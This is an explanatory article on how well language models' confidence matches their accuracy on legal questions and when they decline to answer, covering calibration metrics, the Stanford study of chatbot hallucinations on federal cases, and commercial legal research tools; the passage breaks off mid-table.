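# Calibration and Abstention of Language Models on Legal Questions

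## What calibration and abstention mean for a legal answer

Calibration and abstention determine how far a person can rely on a language model's answer to a legal question. Confidence here means a number from 0 to 1 for how likely an answer is to be right. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of its answers at 0.8 confidence are correct. A model abstains when it declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge, the facts are insufficient, or none of the answers offered is right. It abstains well if the questions it declines are the ones it would have got wrong. Most of the detailed evidence on both comes from United States law in English, and it may not carry over to other legal systems or languages.

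Suppose a tenant in an imaginary state asks a chatbot whether she can get her whole deposit back because the landlord sent the list of deductions late. The model may be unable to answer for four different reasons. First, it may not know how many days the statute gives a landlord to send the list. Second, it may know deposit law in general but lack the authority that decides her question. This can happen even with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search supplies the model with documents before it answers, if the search returns decisions from the wrong state. Third, a decisive fact may be missing, such as the day she gave the landlord her new address, if the deadline runs from that day. Fourth, the law may be unsettled, with one appeals court holding that a late landlord loses every deduction and another that he keeps them and pays a small penalty.

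These four cases call for different responses, but the standard metrics treat them alike. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, separate epistemic uncertainty, which more training or better retrieval could reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the question itself. The unknown deadline and the missing decision are epistemic. The missing date and the split between the courts are aleatoric, and they recommend abstention for that kind of uncertainty. This advice fits law only loosely, because somebody can ask the tenant for the missing date, and a lawyer who finds a split between courts normally describes it. It is harder to say what a probability of 0.5 means when judges disagree.

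Courts have seen the results when a model answers a legal question instead of abstaining. A hallucination is an answer that misstates the law or a legal source, including a citation that does not support the claim, though studies define the term differently. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case of June 2023, lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the other side challenged the citations, the lawyers defended them and filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists this and other matters in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. The list omits nearly all mere allegations and all fake citations that no court has addressed. It had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November, as Robert reported in *Meet the researcher tracking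 hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and told Robert that there are not many cases, all things considered. The list has no denominator, so it cannot give an error rate for any model. It also includes only errors that somebody noticed, and a real case cited for something it never held is harder to notice than an invented case.

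### Calibration in numbers

To measure calibration, a tester needs two things for each answer: the confidence and a verdict on whether the answer was right. Expected calibration error (ECE) puts answers of similar confidence into groups, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

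Here $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ is the number of groups, and $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$. $\text{acc}_m$ is the group's accuracy, and $\text{conf}_m$ is its average confidence.

Say a model answers twenty questions on tenancy law. It gives ten answers a confidence of 0.9, and six of them are right. It gives the other ten 0.6, and again six are right. At 0.9 the gap is 0.3, and at 0.6 there is no gap. Each group holds half of the answers, so

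$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{10}{20}\,|0.6 - 0.9| + \tfrac{10}{20}\,|0.6 - 0.6| = 0.15$$

All of that error comes from the answers at 0.9, which are also the ones a user is least likely to check.

Overconfidence, defined as average confidence minus accuracy, shows whether a model is too confident or not confident enough overall, which ECE does not. Here it is 0.75 minus 0.60, or 0.15, the same as the ECE. The two figures differ when a model is too confident in some answers and not confident enough in others. ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. If the ten answers at 0.6 had a confidence of 0.3 instead, with six still right, ECE would be 0.3 with two groups but zero with one, because average confidence and accuracy over all twenty would both be 0.6. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that researchers rarely justify the groups they choose.

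Comparing the ECE of two models is riskier still, because a lower ECE on a legal test may only mean that the model answers more legal questions correctly. If a model gives every answer the same confidence $q$ and gets a share $a$ of them right, its ECE is $|a - q|$. At a constant confidence of 0.95, a model that is right 60% of the time has an ECE of 0.35 and one that is right 85% of the time has an ECE of 0.10, although both assign confidence in the same way. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, found that differences in ECE between models were negatively correlated with differences in accuracy (−0.67 over 40 comparisons). When they matched the models for accuracy, the one that had looked better calibrated often lost its lead.

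### Confidence that cannot sort answers

A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. But its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check, because right and wrong answers get the same score. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where every answer has a confidence of 0.8, 80% are right, and every wrong answer confuses minutes with hours. ECE is again zero, even though anyone who knew the pattern could predict each error. A legal counterpart would be a model that is right about every state except one.

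*TCSAlgBench* (2026) tested models on 398 research-level problems in theoretical computer science. An external verifier accepted about 2% of the proofs Claude Opus 4.8 wrote, and the model's calibration error (a root-mean-square relative of ECE) was also about 2%. GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting had 18.1% of its proofs accepted and a calibration error of 10.8%. Opus looks better calibrated, but a model with its acceptance rate could get an error that low by giving every proof a confidence near 2%, which wouldn't help anyone identify the few acceptable proofs.

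The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. It partly reflects how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which expected calibration error (ECE) does not measure. Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly. The first gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. The second gives half of its answers 0.9 and half 0.3, and is right at exactly those rates. Both have zero ECE, but the first has a Brier score of 0.24 and the second has 0.15.

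Discrimination, the more direct measure, is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual metric is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. The constant model scores 0.5 because every comparison is a tie.

Discrimination determines how much a system gains by abstaining. A system usually answers only when its confidence reaches a set threshold, and abstains otherwise. The table sorts ten invented answers by confidence and applies two thresholds.

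| Confidence | The model's answer | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | right | answers | answers |
| 0.92 | right | answers | answers |
| 0.90 | wrong | answers | answers |
| 0.85 | right | answers | answers |
| 0.80 | right | answers | answers |
| 0.70 | right | answers | abstains (false abstention) |
| 0.65 | wrong | answers | abstains |
| 0.55 | right | answers | abstains (false abstention) |
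| 0.40 | wrong | abstains | abstains |
| 0.30 | wrong | abstains | abstains |

Six answers are right and four are wrong, which makes 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 19 of these pairs, so AUROC is 19/24, or about 0.79. Without a threshold, the system is wrong 40% of the time.

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and the selective error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. At a threshold of 0.50, coverage is 80% and the selective error rate is 2 in 8, or 25%. At 0.75, coverage drops to 50% and the selective error rate to 1 in 5, or 20%. The higher threshold removes one wrong answer but adds two false abstentions, which are questions the system declined but would have answered correctly. Those two are 20% of all questions, 40% of the abstentions and a third of the right answers, so a false abstention rate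 needs a stated denominator. The wrong answer at 0.90 is above both thresholds. To exclude it, the system would have to answer only the top two questions and lose four right answers.

Researchers call this selective prediction, and *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the aim as the lowest possible error at a given level of coverage. The framework assumes that each question has a right answer, even when the model abstains. *I-CALM* (2026), which studies how prompts can get a model to withhold doubtful answers, makes this assumption explicit by using only questions with a verifiable answer. The assumption fails for the tenant's question when the date is missing, because abstaining or asking for the date is then the correct response. Where the date may be missing, discrimination means ranking answerable questions above unanswerable ones, and a false abstention is a refusal to answer when the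 file contains the date.

A developer can often repair calibration by remapping the raw confidence numbers, for instance changing every 0.9 to 0.6. Discrimination is harder to repair. Dey and colleagues show that a correction that keeps the answers in the same order leaves AUROC and the error at every level of coverage unchanged. Such a correction changes only where the threshold should be set.

### Three ways to obtain a confidence

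A model's confidence score can come from its internal probabilities, from agreement among its repeated answers, or from what it writes when someone asks how sure it is.

A language model produces text in tokens, pieces roughly the size of a short word, and assigns each token a probability given the text before it. If an answer has $T$ tokens, with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_T$, the probability of the whole answer is their product:

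$$P(\text{answer}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T$$

For a multiple-choice question, the probability a model assigns to the letter C can be used as its confidence in option C. A decision model, which returns a probability for each option offered and writes no text, gives these numbers directly. For longer answers, the total probability shrinks with length. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, has a total probability of about 0.13. Taking the $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens, brings the figure back to 0.99, but the result measures how predictable the wording is, and a false statement of a deadline can be very predictable.

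Measuring confidence by how often repeated answers agree avoids the wording problem. The tester asks the same question ten times, with some randomness in the output. If seven answers give the tenant her whole deposit, the confidence is 0.7. This takes ten times as much computation, and someone has to decide which answers count as the same. That is trivial for letters or numbers, but it takes legal judgement when two paragraphs of advice reach the same result under different conditions.

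Stated confidence is the easiest of these numbers to obtain, and the only one available to an ordinary chatbot user, because it needs no access to the model's internals. But *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that it is biased. Models give more confidence to an answer framed as their own than to the identical answer framed as a user's, by up to 19.5% on a set of school mathematics problems.

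### Which confidence is best calibrated

For long answers, the best evidence favours agreement. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 models with downloadable weights, on seven sets of science and mathematics questions. The average response ranged from 286 tokens on an arithmetic set to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They applied every method to the same stored responses, so chance differences between answers could not favour one method over another.

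Only agreement was well calibrated. Stated confidence clustered at a few high values, and in instruction-tuned models it was unrelated to accuracy. Multiplying token-level confidences across the whole answer gave figures near zero whether the answer was right or wrong. Asking the model whether its own answer was true, and taking the probability it gave to "true", produced figures near 1 for many models.

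A separate experiment with single-letter answers suggests why the internal probabilities perform so poorly. Instruction tuning had pushed many models to put nearly all of their probability on one option, whatever the question. Müller and colleagues warn that ECE can still be low if the collapsed value happens to be close to the model's accuracy, and that no later correction can restore the lost ranking. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which compare several options in their written reasoning, showed little of this collapse. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) also found that token probabilities pooled over a model's full reasoning do separate right from wrong answers in mathematics.

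Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, gives a reason not to rely too much on agreement among a model's repeated answers. In the study, 53 participants in a graduate course collected 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, fifty per question. On GPQA, at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini did better when it reasoned step by step, with 28% of its high-agreement answers wrong.

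The two findings conflict less than they seem to because the experiments differed. Müller and colleagues had models reason about each option separately and scored each verdict, so rejecting a wrong option counted as a success. The GPT-4.1 runs had no instruction to reason step by step, so picking the same answer fifty times may reflect little more than a fixed tendency to choose it. Ding compared the methods directly on 50 GPQA questions and measured an ECE of 0.30 for agreement, 0.32 for stated confidence and 0.39 for the true-or-false check, but that is far too few questions to show which method is better calibrated.

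Müller and colleagues name three conditions under which agreement across runs is unreliable: the model makes the same mistake every time, the question allows more than one reading, or the step that groups equivalent answers goes wrong. None of these caused systematic problems on their science questions, but all three seem more likely in law. A model that has learned the wrong deadline will repeat it on every run, unsettled questions allow more than one answer, and it is hard to tell which pieces of legal advice are equivalent.

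Neither stated confidence nor token probabilities are consistently better calibrated. On AfriMMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test in African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities, but almost no difference between the two in English. This is one reason to doubt that results from English-language legal tests will transfer to other languages.

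Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, also found the two about equal in English, with a slight edge for stated confidence, in the three models they could compare. Their main result concerns difficulty. They registered their analysis plan in advance and tested 11 models of the 2024 and 2025 generation on six sets of questions. Average stated confidence was 88% and accuracy 79%. The excess came from the hard sets. On easy science and reading questions nearly all of the models were underconfident, while on the analytical reasoning part of the LSAT, the US law school admission test, accuracy was 58.6% and the models were overconfident. (That part of the test consists of logic puzzles and needs no law.)

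In one experiment that varied only the difficulty, models guessed the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die, and stated how likely the guess was to fall within a certain number of years of the truth. US life tables supplied the true probabilities. For a margin of one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For a margin of twenty years, they were 80.5% and 92.0%. Confidence rose too little as the questions got easier, so the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Reasoning models' confidence followed the true probability much more closely than that of other models (a correlation of 0.94 against 0.48). If the same pattern holds for legal questions, a model's stated confidence gives the weakest warning on hard questions, where a lawyer would most want one. Training adds to the problem because most benchmarks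 give an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

Some newer models are still miscalibrated. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all of its answers in the top confidence band, at about 98%, but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated unless the evidence it needed was buried in other material. The direction of the error also varies. When coding agents estimated their own test scores in *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 guessed about 20 points too high, while Claude Opus 5 typically guessed more than 10 points too low.

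Even frontier models can be overconfident on hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average stated chance of success was 0.617, but its success rate was 0.103, for an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.513. More often than not, though, it gave a higher chance to the conjectures it resolved than to those it did not. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that every model tested overestimated its success on 1,140 programming tasks, though most still ranked the tasks by likely success better than random ordering would. Such estimates can support a threshold for abstaining, provided someone sets it from observed results and does not read 0.6 as a 60% chance.

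Developers' documents give little help in setting a confidence threshold. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any. In a pilot for *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence averaged 0.91 on the wrong holdings it picked, so it isn't safe to assume that a new model does better on law. A law firm that wants to act on a model's stated confidence has to test it first on legal questions whose answers the firm already knows.

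## Stanford's 2024 test of chatbots on federal court cases

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) reported the first large measurement of calibration on legal questions. The team, from Stanford and Yale, asked four chatbots about United States federal court cases: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Newer models replaced all four long ago, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of a chatbot of late 2026. The mismatches between the models' confidence and their accuracy are still instructive, and few later studies of legal errors have measured confidence.

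The team drew 5,000 cases from each of three levels of federal court: the Supreme Court, the courts of appeals, and the district courts, where most federal cases start. It balanced the sample across years and, for the lower courts, across regions, so many of the cases are old or obscure. It asked the models fourteen kinds of question, most of them both with and without three worked examples in the prompt. The test took more than 800,000 queries in all.

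The team had the right answer on record for nine kinds of question. The simpler ones asked whether a case exists, which court decided it, what its citation is and who wrote the majority opinion. The harder ones asked whether the court affirmed or reversed the decision below, whether two cases agree, and in what year the Supreme Court overruled a decision. They also asked for a quotation from the opinion or a precedent it cites. An answer that did not match the record counted as a hallucination. GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of these questions and Llama 2 on 88%, with the other two models in between. Hallucinations were most common for district court cases and least common for Supreme Court cases.

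The other five kinds of question, such as those about a case's factual background or central holding, have no simple record to check answers against. The team asked a model each of these questions twice, with some randomness in the output, and used GPT-4 to look for contradictions, because contradictory answers cannot both be right. This gives only a minimum error rate, since it misses cases where a model makes the same mistake twice. GPT-4 contradicted itself on the central holding of 60 out of 100 Supreme Court cases and 83 out of 100 appeals court cases.

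### Confidence from ten repeated answers

Dahl and colleagues did not have access to the internal probabilities of three of the four models, so they estimated confidence from how consistently a model answered the same question. They took a model's main answer with the randomness turned off, then asked the question ten more times with it on. The share of those ten samples that matched the main answer was the confidence. They calculated expected calibration error (ECE) from these figures, using ten groups of equal size and subtracting an estimate of the metric's statistical bias.

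The detailed calibration figures cover seven of the nine kinds of question with a recorded answer. They leave out quotations and cited precedents, where agreement among a model's answers would be a poor measure of its confidence. An opinion contains hundreds of sentences that a model could correctly quote, so a model that knew the text well might give ten different right answers and get a confidence of zero.

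In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) later compared 300 of the central holdings that the models had stated with the actual cases in Westlaw, a commercial legal database. The original data marked 115 of the 300 as free of contradiction, but only 42 of the 300 were correct, so at least 73 of the 115 consistent answers (63%) were wrong. This supports the worry that a model which has learned a legal mistake will repeat it, although comparing two answers is a cruder test than comparing ten, and the calibration figures do not cover holdings.

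### Calibration by model, question and court

Across all questions with recorded answers, ECE was 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2. GPT-4 was the most accurate of the four but was worse calibrated than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. The table gives the hallucination rate, followed by the ECE, for some of the questions when asked without examples in the prompt.

| Question and court | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 |
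|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? (appeals) | 23.7% / 0.124 | 0.3% / 0.007 | 2.5% / 0.182 | 15.7% / 0.117 |
| Which court? (Supreme Court) | 0.0% / 0.000 | 0.0% / 0.000 | 0.0% / 0.000 | 0.3% / 0.003 |
| Which court? (appeals) | 49.0% / 0.362 | 64.5% / 0.322 | 70.3% / 0.184 | 70.0% / 0.387 |
| Which court? (district) | 82.9% / 0.133 | 81.5% / 0.163 | 83.9% / 0.132 | 81.5% / 0.163 |
| What citation? (appeals) | 72.7% / 0.143 | 75.4% / 0.073 | 100.0% / 0.004 | 99.9% / 0.036 |
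| Which author? (Supreme Court) | 79.9% / 0.443 | 79.6% / 0.208 | 81.6% / 0.130 | 88.4% / 0.419 |
| Which author? (appeals) | 95.4% / 0.349 | 96.5% / 0.094 | 98.8% / 0.131 | 99.1% / 0.583 |
| Which author? (district) | 92.2% / 0.302 | 91.1% / 0.228 | 98.8% / 0.063 | 98.7% / 0.305 |

GPT-4 was worse calibrated than GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 when asked which justice wrote a Supreme Court opinion, although all three were right 18% to 20% of the time. If the whole calibration error (ECE) was overconfidence, a model's average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE. That makes about 0.64 for GPT-4 (0.20 plus 0.44), 0.41 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for PaLM 2. GPT-4 repeated its wrong names far more consistently than GPT-3.5 did. Dahl and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's hallucinations are more likely to mislead users. That is plausible for users who check an answer by asking again, but those who ask only once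 don't see how consistently the model repeats it.

PaLM 2's low ECE is partly a result of how often it was wrong. It got almost no appeals court citations right, and its ECE on that question was 0.004. When a model generates a different false citation each time, few samples match the main answer, so its confidence and accuracy are both near zero. When the prompt included three examples, Llama 2 answered that none of the real cases existed and repeated this in almost every sample, so its ECE was above 0.99. Both models were wrong on practically every question, but a confidence threshold would have withheld PaLM 2's false citations and let Llama 2's answers through.

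A low ECE can also be misleading when a model is nearly always right. GPT-3.5 had an ECE of 0.007 when asked whether appeals court cases exist, but every case in that test was real, and GPT-3.5 answered yes for nearly all of them. When the team asked about invented appeals court cases, GPT-3.5 answered yes for 80% of them.

Dahl and colleagues' own figures contain exceptions to their claim that the calibration error was always in the direction of overconfidence. PaLM 2 was right about the existence of 97.5% of the appeals court cases, and its ECE on them was 0.182. Because confidence cannot go above 1, overconfidence can account for at most 0.025 of that error, and the rest must be underconfidence. The pooled figure partly hides such differences, because underconfidence on one question can offset overconfidence on another.

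The paper also reports worse calibration on complex questions and lower courts. The first claim fits the results on whether two cases agree. Models did little better than guessing, with error rates of 46% to 50%, and ECE without examples ranged from 0.165 for PaLM 2 to 0.564 for Llama 2. Calibration did not consistently worsen in lower courts, however. Naming the court is trivial for Supreme Court cases, because the citation in the prompt identifies it, and much harder for appeals cases, which have 13 possible courts. With 94 possible district courts, accuracy fell further, but ECE improved for every model. GPT-4's ECE on authorship also improved at each step down from the Supreme Court. This is probably because a model's sampled answers vary widely when it has almost no information about the answer, which lowers its confidence towards its accuracy.

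### How often the models abstained

Dahl and colleagues counted an abstention as a non-hallucination, reasoning that a model that declines to answer has not misstated anything. Abstentions were rare on most questions. No model abstained more than 0.2% of the time when asked whether a case exists, which court decided it, or whether the court affirmed or reversed. PaLM 2 abstained no more than 0.7% of the time on any question.

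GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did abstain often when asked for quotations and citations, and this makes their hallucination rates hard to read. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 declined to quote from 99.9% of appeals court opinions, so its hallucination rate there was 0.1%. On Supreme Court opinions it declined 68.6% of the time and hallucinated 31.2% of the time, which leaves about 0.2% for correct quotations. Almost every quotation it did offer was wrong. (No model did much better. For a sample that includes famous opinions this is suspiciously low, and the program that matched quotations to opinions may be partly responsible.)

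How often GPT-3.5 abstained depended heavily on the format of the prompt. Without examples, it declined to quote from 77.1% of Supreme Court opinions, and its hallucination rate was 22.9%. When the prompt included three examples that each showed a quotation, it never declined, and its hallucination rate rose to 100%.

Giving GPT-4 examples made it abstain more on citation questions. The table splits its results with examples into three outcomes and adds the selective error rate, which is the share of answers that were wrong when it didn't abstain.

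| GPT-4 asked for a citation | Wrong | Abstained | Right | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court | 68.9% | 17.5% | 13.6% | 83.5% |
| Appeals courts | 46.8% | 52.7% | 0.5% | 98.9% |
| District courts | 27.0% | 72.9% | 0.1% | 99.6% |

GPT-4 could correctly cite almost no district court cases. It abstained on nearly three quarters of them, which was the right response and made its hallucination rate on citations lower for district courts than for other federal courts. But almost every district court citation it did give was wrong.

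### Dissents and overrulings that never happened

People new to an area of law often ask questions based on a mistake. To test how the models would respond, Dahl and colleagues took 1,000 real Supreme Court cases and 1,000 real appeals court cases and asked what a named judge had argued in dissent in each, although that judge had not dissented. They also asked what year the Supreme Court had overruled each of 1,000 decisions that it had never overruled. Any reply that did not supply the requested information counted as a success. The table shows how often each model answered as if the false premise were true.

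| False premise | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissent, Supreme Court | 69.1% | 33.8% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Dissent, appeals courts | 84.2% | 40.8% | 98.3% | 2.1% |
| Overruling, Supreme Court | 53.1% | 82.1% | 100.0% | 2.7% |

The overruling prompt required the model to provide only the year, so pointing out the mistake would have violated the instruction. This may have raised the failure rates. The dissent prompt had no such restriction, but GPT-4 still described a nonexistent Supreme Court dissent more than two thirds of the time.

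Llama 2's near-perfect score is misleading. Many of its "successful" replies about dissents contained the claim that the case or the judge did not exist, although both were real. These replies were scored as rejecting the premise, but a litigant who believed one would have replaced one false belief with another. When the Supreme Court really had overruled a decision, Llama 2 got the year wrong 97% of the time.

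The team's test with invented cases, such as *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*, gives a slightly better picture of the models' knowledge. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 accepted 76% to 83% of real cases, depending on the court, and at most 6.6% of invented ones. Llama 2 accepted 70% to 84% of real cases and no invented ones. Dahl and colleagues attribute this to a tendency in both models to answer that a case does not exist. That explanation fits Llama 2's answers when the prompt included examples. Without examples, however, both models clearly distinguished real cases from invented ones, although names like SolarFlare may have made the task easy.

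### Correcting confidence after the fact

Dahl and colleagues then tried to repair the confidence scores with Platt scaling, a standard method that fits an S-shaped curve to answers already marked right or wrong. In its usual form, it replaces a confidence $c$ with

$$c' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a c + b)}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two numbers that best fit the marked answers. Pooled ECE fell from 0.190 to 0.033 for GPT-4, from 0.099 to 0.051 for GPT-3.5, from 0.057 to 0.049 for PaLM 2 and from 0.421 to 0.035 for Llama 2.

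Rescaling moved Llama 2 from last place to second in calibration, although the model's knowledge of law had not changed. Its confidence scores now all fell between 0 and 0.3, which is appropriate for a model that is usually wrong. A system that used Llama 2 and answered only at a confidence of 0.5 or more would never have answered. The other three models remained poorly calibrated between 0.2 and 0.4, so a threshold in that range would have been unreliable for them.

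When $a$ is positive, the formula also keeps the answers in the same order, so it cannot improve discrimination. The paper gives no AUROC, so it is hard to say how many hallucinations a well-chosen threshold would have caught.

### What later studies have measured

Most later work counts errors. Liu and colleagues reconstructed 92 drafting prompts from real court filings that contained hallucinated citations. They gave the prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default for free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They then checked the more than 8,000 case citations the models produced. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases.

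The early GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, a statistically significant difference. These are minimum figures, because a citation to a real case counts as correct even if the case never held what it was cited for. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which are harder to check.

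These rates are much lower than those in *Large Legal Fictions*, partly because the task is easier. Dahl and colleagues picked cases at random and asked for each one's citation, and GPT-3.5 hallucinated 68% to 75% of the time. A model that drafts a brief can choose which cases to cite, and the GPT-3.5 models mostly cited landmark cases. Avoiding obscure cases is a little like abstention, except that the user never sees what the model left out.

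Results from Thailand suggest the rise with GPT-5.1 may not apply to statutes. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law and counted how often they cited nonexistent laws or sections from memory. The 13 proprietary models had rates at or near zero, while some small open-weight models invented around a fifth of the sections they cited. Statutes are probably easier to memorise than court decisions because a country has far fewer of them.

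Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI agents could find errors that the researchers had planted in legal briefs. Some models had to do this with evidence missing. The test set included 132 correct citations that could not be found in a free case database. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 65.9% of them as hallucinated, and GPT-5 marked 25.0%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 through other sources and left 33 undecided, which was the right response when it could not tell whether they were correct.

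Two newer models abstained at very different rates in *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025), which asked whether one case had overruled another and allowed the answer "unknown". Out of 236 questions, GPT-5 got 178 right and 55 wrong and abstained on 3, while Gemini Pro got 100 right and 5 wrong and abstained on 131. GPT-5 was much more accurate overall, but its selective error rate was 24%, against 5% for Gemini Pro. When the researchers reversed the cases, so that the older one would have had to overrule the newer, both models rejected the premise every time. That is far better than GPT-4's record on false overrulings, but the models could have answered correctly from the dates alone.

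Nobody appears to have repeated the calibration measurement of *Large Legal Fictions* on current models. The closest studies use other tasks and ask models to state their confidence. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) had three chatbots rate their confidence in legal conclusions from 1 to 10 and counted the wrong answers rated 9 or 10. These made up 31.7% of all cases for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. The paper does not present this as a measure of calibration, and a chatbot that makes more mistakes will tend to score worse on it regardless of its confidence. *Commit or Abstain?* includes a small pilot on GPT-6 Luna's stated confidence when it picks a court's holding from a list.

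Outside law, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that larger models had better Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation. However, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the study, had the worst score of all. The questions and answers from *Large Legal Fictions* are public, so the test would be easy to repeat. But if a chatbot has access to a case database, many of the questions would now test whether it can look up a record. Dahl and colleagues expected such systems to solve these simpler questions soon, or at least to hide the errors.

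## Commercial legal research tools that decline to answer

Between October 2023 and January 2024, legal publishers launched AI research tools promoted as a remedy for invented cases. Unlike the chatbots in the Stanford and Yale test, these tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which draws on the publisher's database. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, said its tool would either answer from reliable sources or not answer at all.

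Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 questions to three of these products in spring 2024: Lexis+ AI and two from Thomson Reuters, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. For comparison, they asked GPT-4 the same questions without a database. The results are now dated. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the test, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study also predates Lexis's Protégé (January 2025) and Westlaw's CoCounsel (August 2025). But the study is still the best public evidence on what commercial tools gain by declining questions.

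### The questions and the grading

The team registered its questions on 22 March 2024, before running them (with one exception), so it could not pick the ones that made the tools fail. It later reworded a few. Excluding the reworded questions lowers each commercial tool's hallucination rate by at most two percentage points. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool and granted access only after the first results came out, so the team ran the Westlaw queries in late May.

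The test set had 80 general research questions, many from bar exam preparation or about well-known doctrines, and 70 questions on points of law that vary by court or had recently changed. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as the year of a decision. The remaining 22 had false premises: ten asked for a case that held the opposite of what a real case had held, ten asked for support for an absurd claim, such as that a pedestrian could be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels, and two asked about the career of a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. The questions were deliberately hard, so the error rates do not estimate how often lawyers would see errors in everyday use.

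Graders with legal training sorted each response into one of three groups:

- Accurate responses were correct and cited valid authority for their main points.
- Hallucinated responses contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim.
- Incomplete responses were refusals, irrelevant replies, or correct answers without the necessary citations.

A fourth evaluator, using only the written criteria, regraded 48 responses and agreed with the original grade 85.4% of the time. A response counted as a hallucination if it contained even one false statement, which put longer answers at a disadvantage. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI.

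Under a special rule for false-premise questions, a reply that no relevant authority could be found counted as accurate, because none existed. A stock refusal that did not say so counted as incomplete.

### Coverage and selective error

The study's headline figures are shares of all 202 questions. To see how reliable a tool was when it did answer, the incomplete responses have to come out of the denominator. Ask Practical Law AI gave 40 accurate, 128 incomplete and 34 hallucinated responses, so

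$$\text{coverage} = \frac{40 + 34}{202} = 36.6\% \qquad \text{selective error rate} = \frac{34}{40 + 34} = 45.9\%$$

The table applies the same arithmetic to all four systems.

| System | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Coverage | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 (64.9%) | 37 (18.3%) | 34 (16.8%) | 165/202 = 81.7% | 34/165 = 20.6% |
| Westlaw | 85 (42.1%) | 51 (25.2%) | 66 (32.7%) | 151/202 = 74.8% | 66/151 = 43.7% |
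| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 (19.8%) | 128 (63.4%) | 34 (16.8%) | 74/202 = 36.6% | 34/74 = 45.9% |
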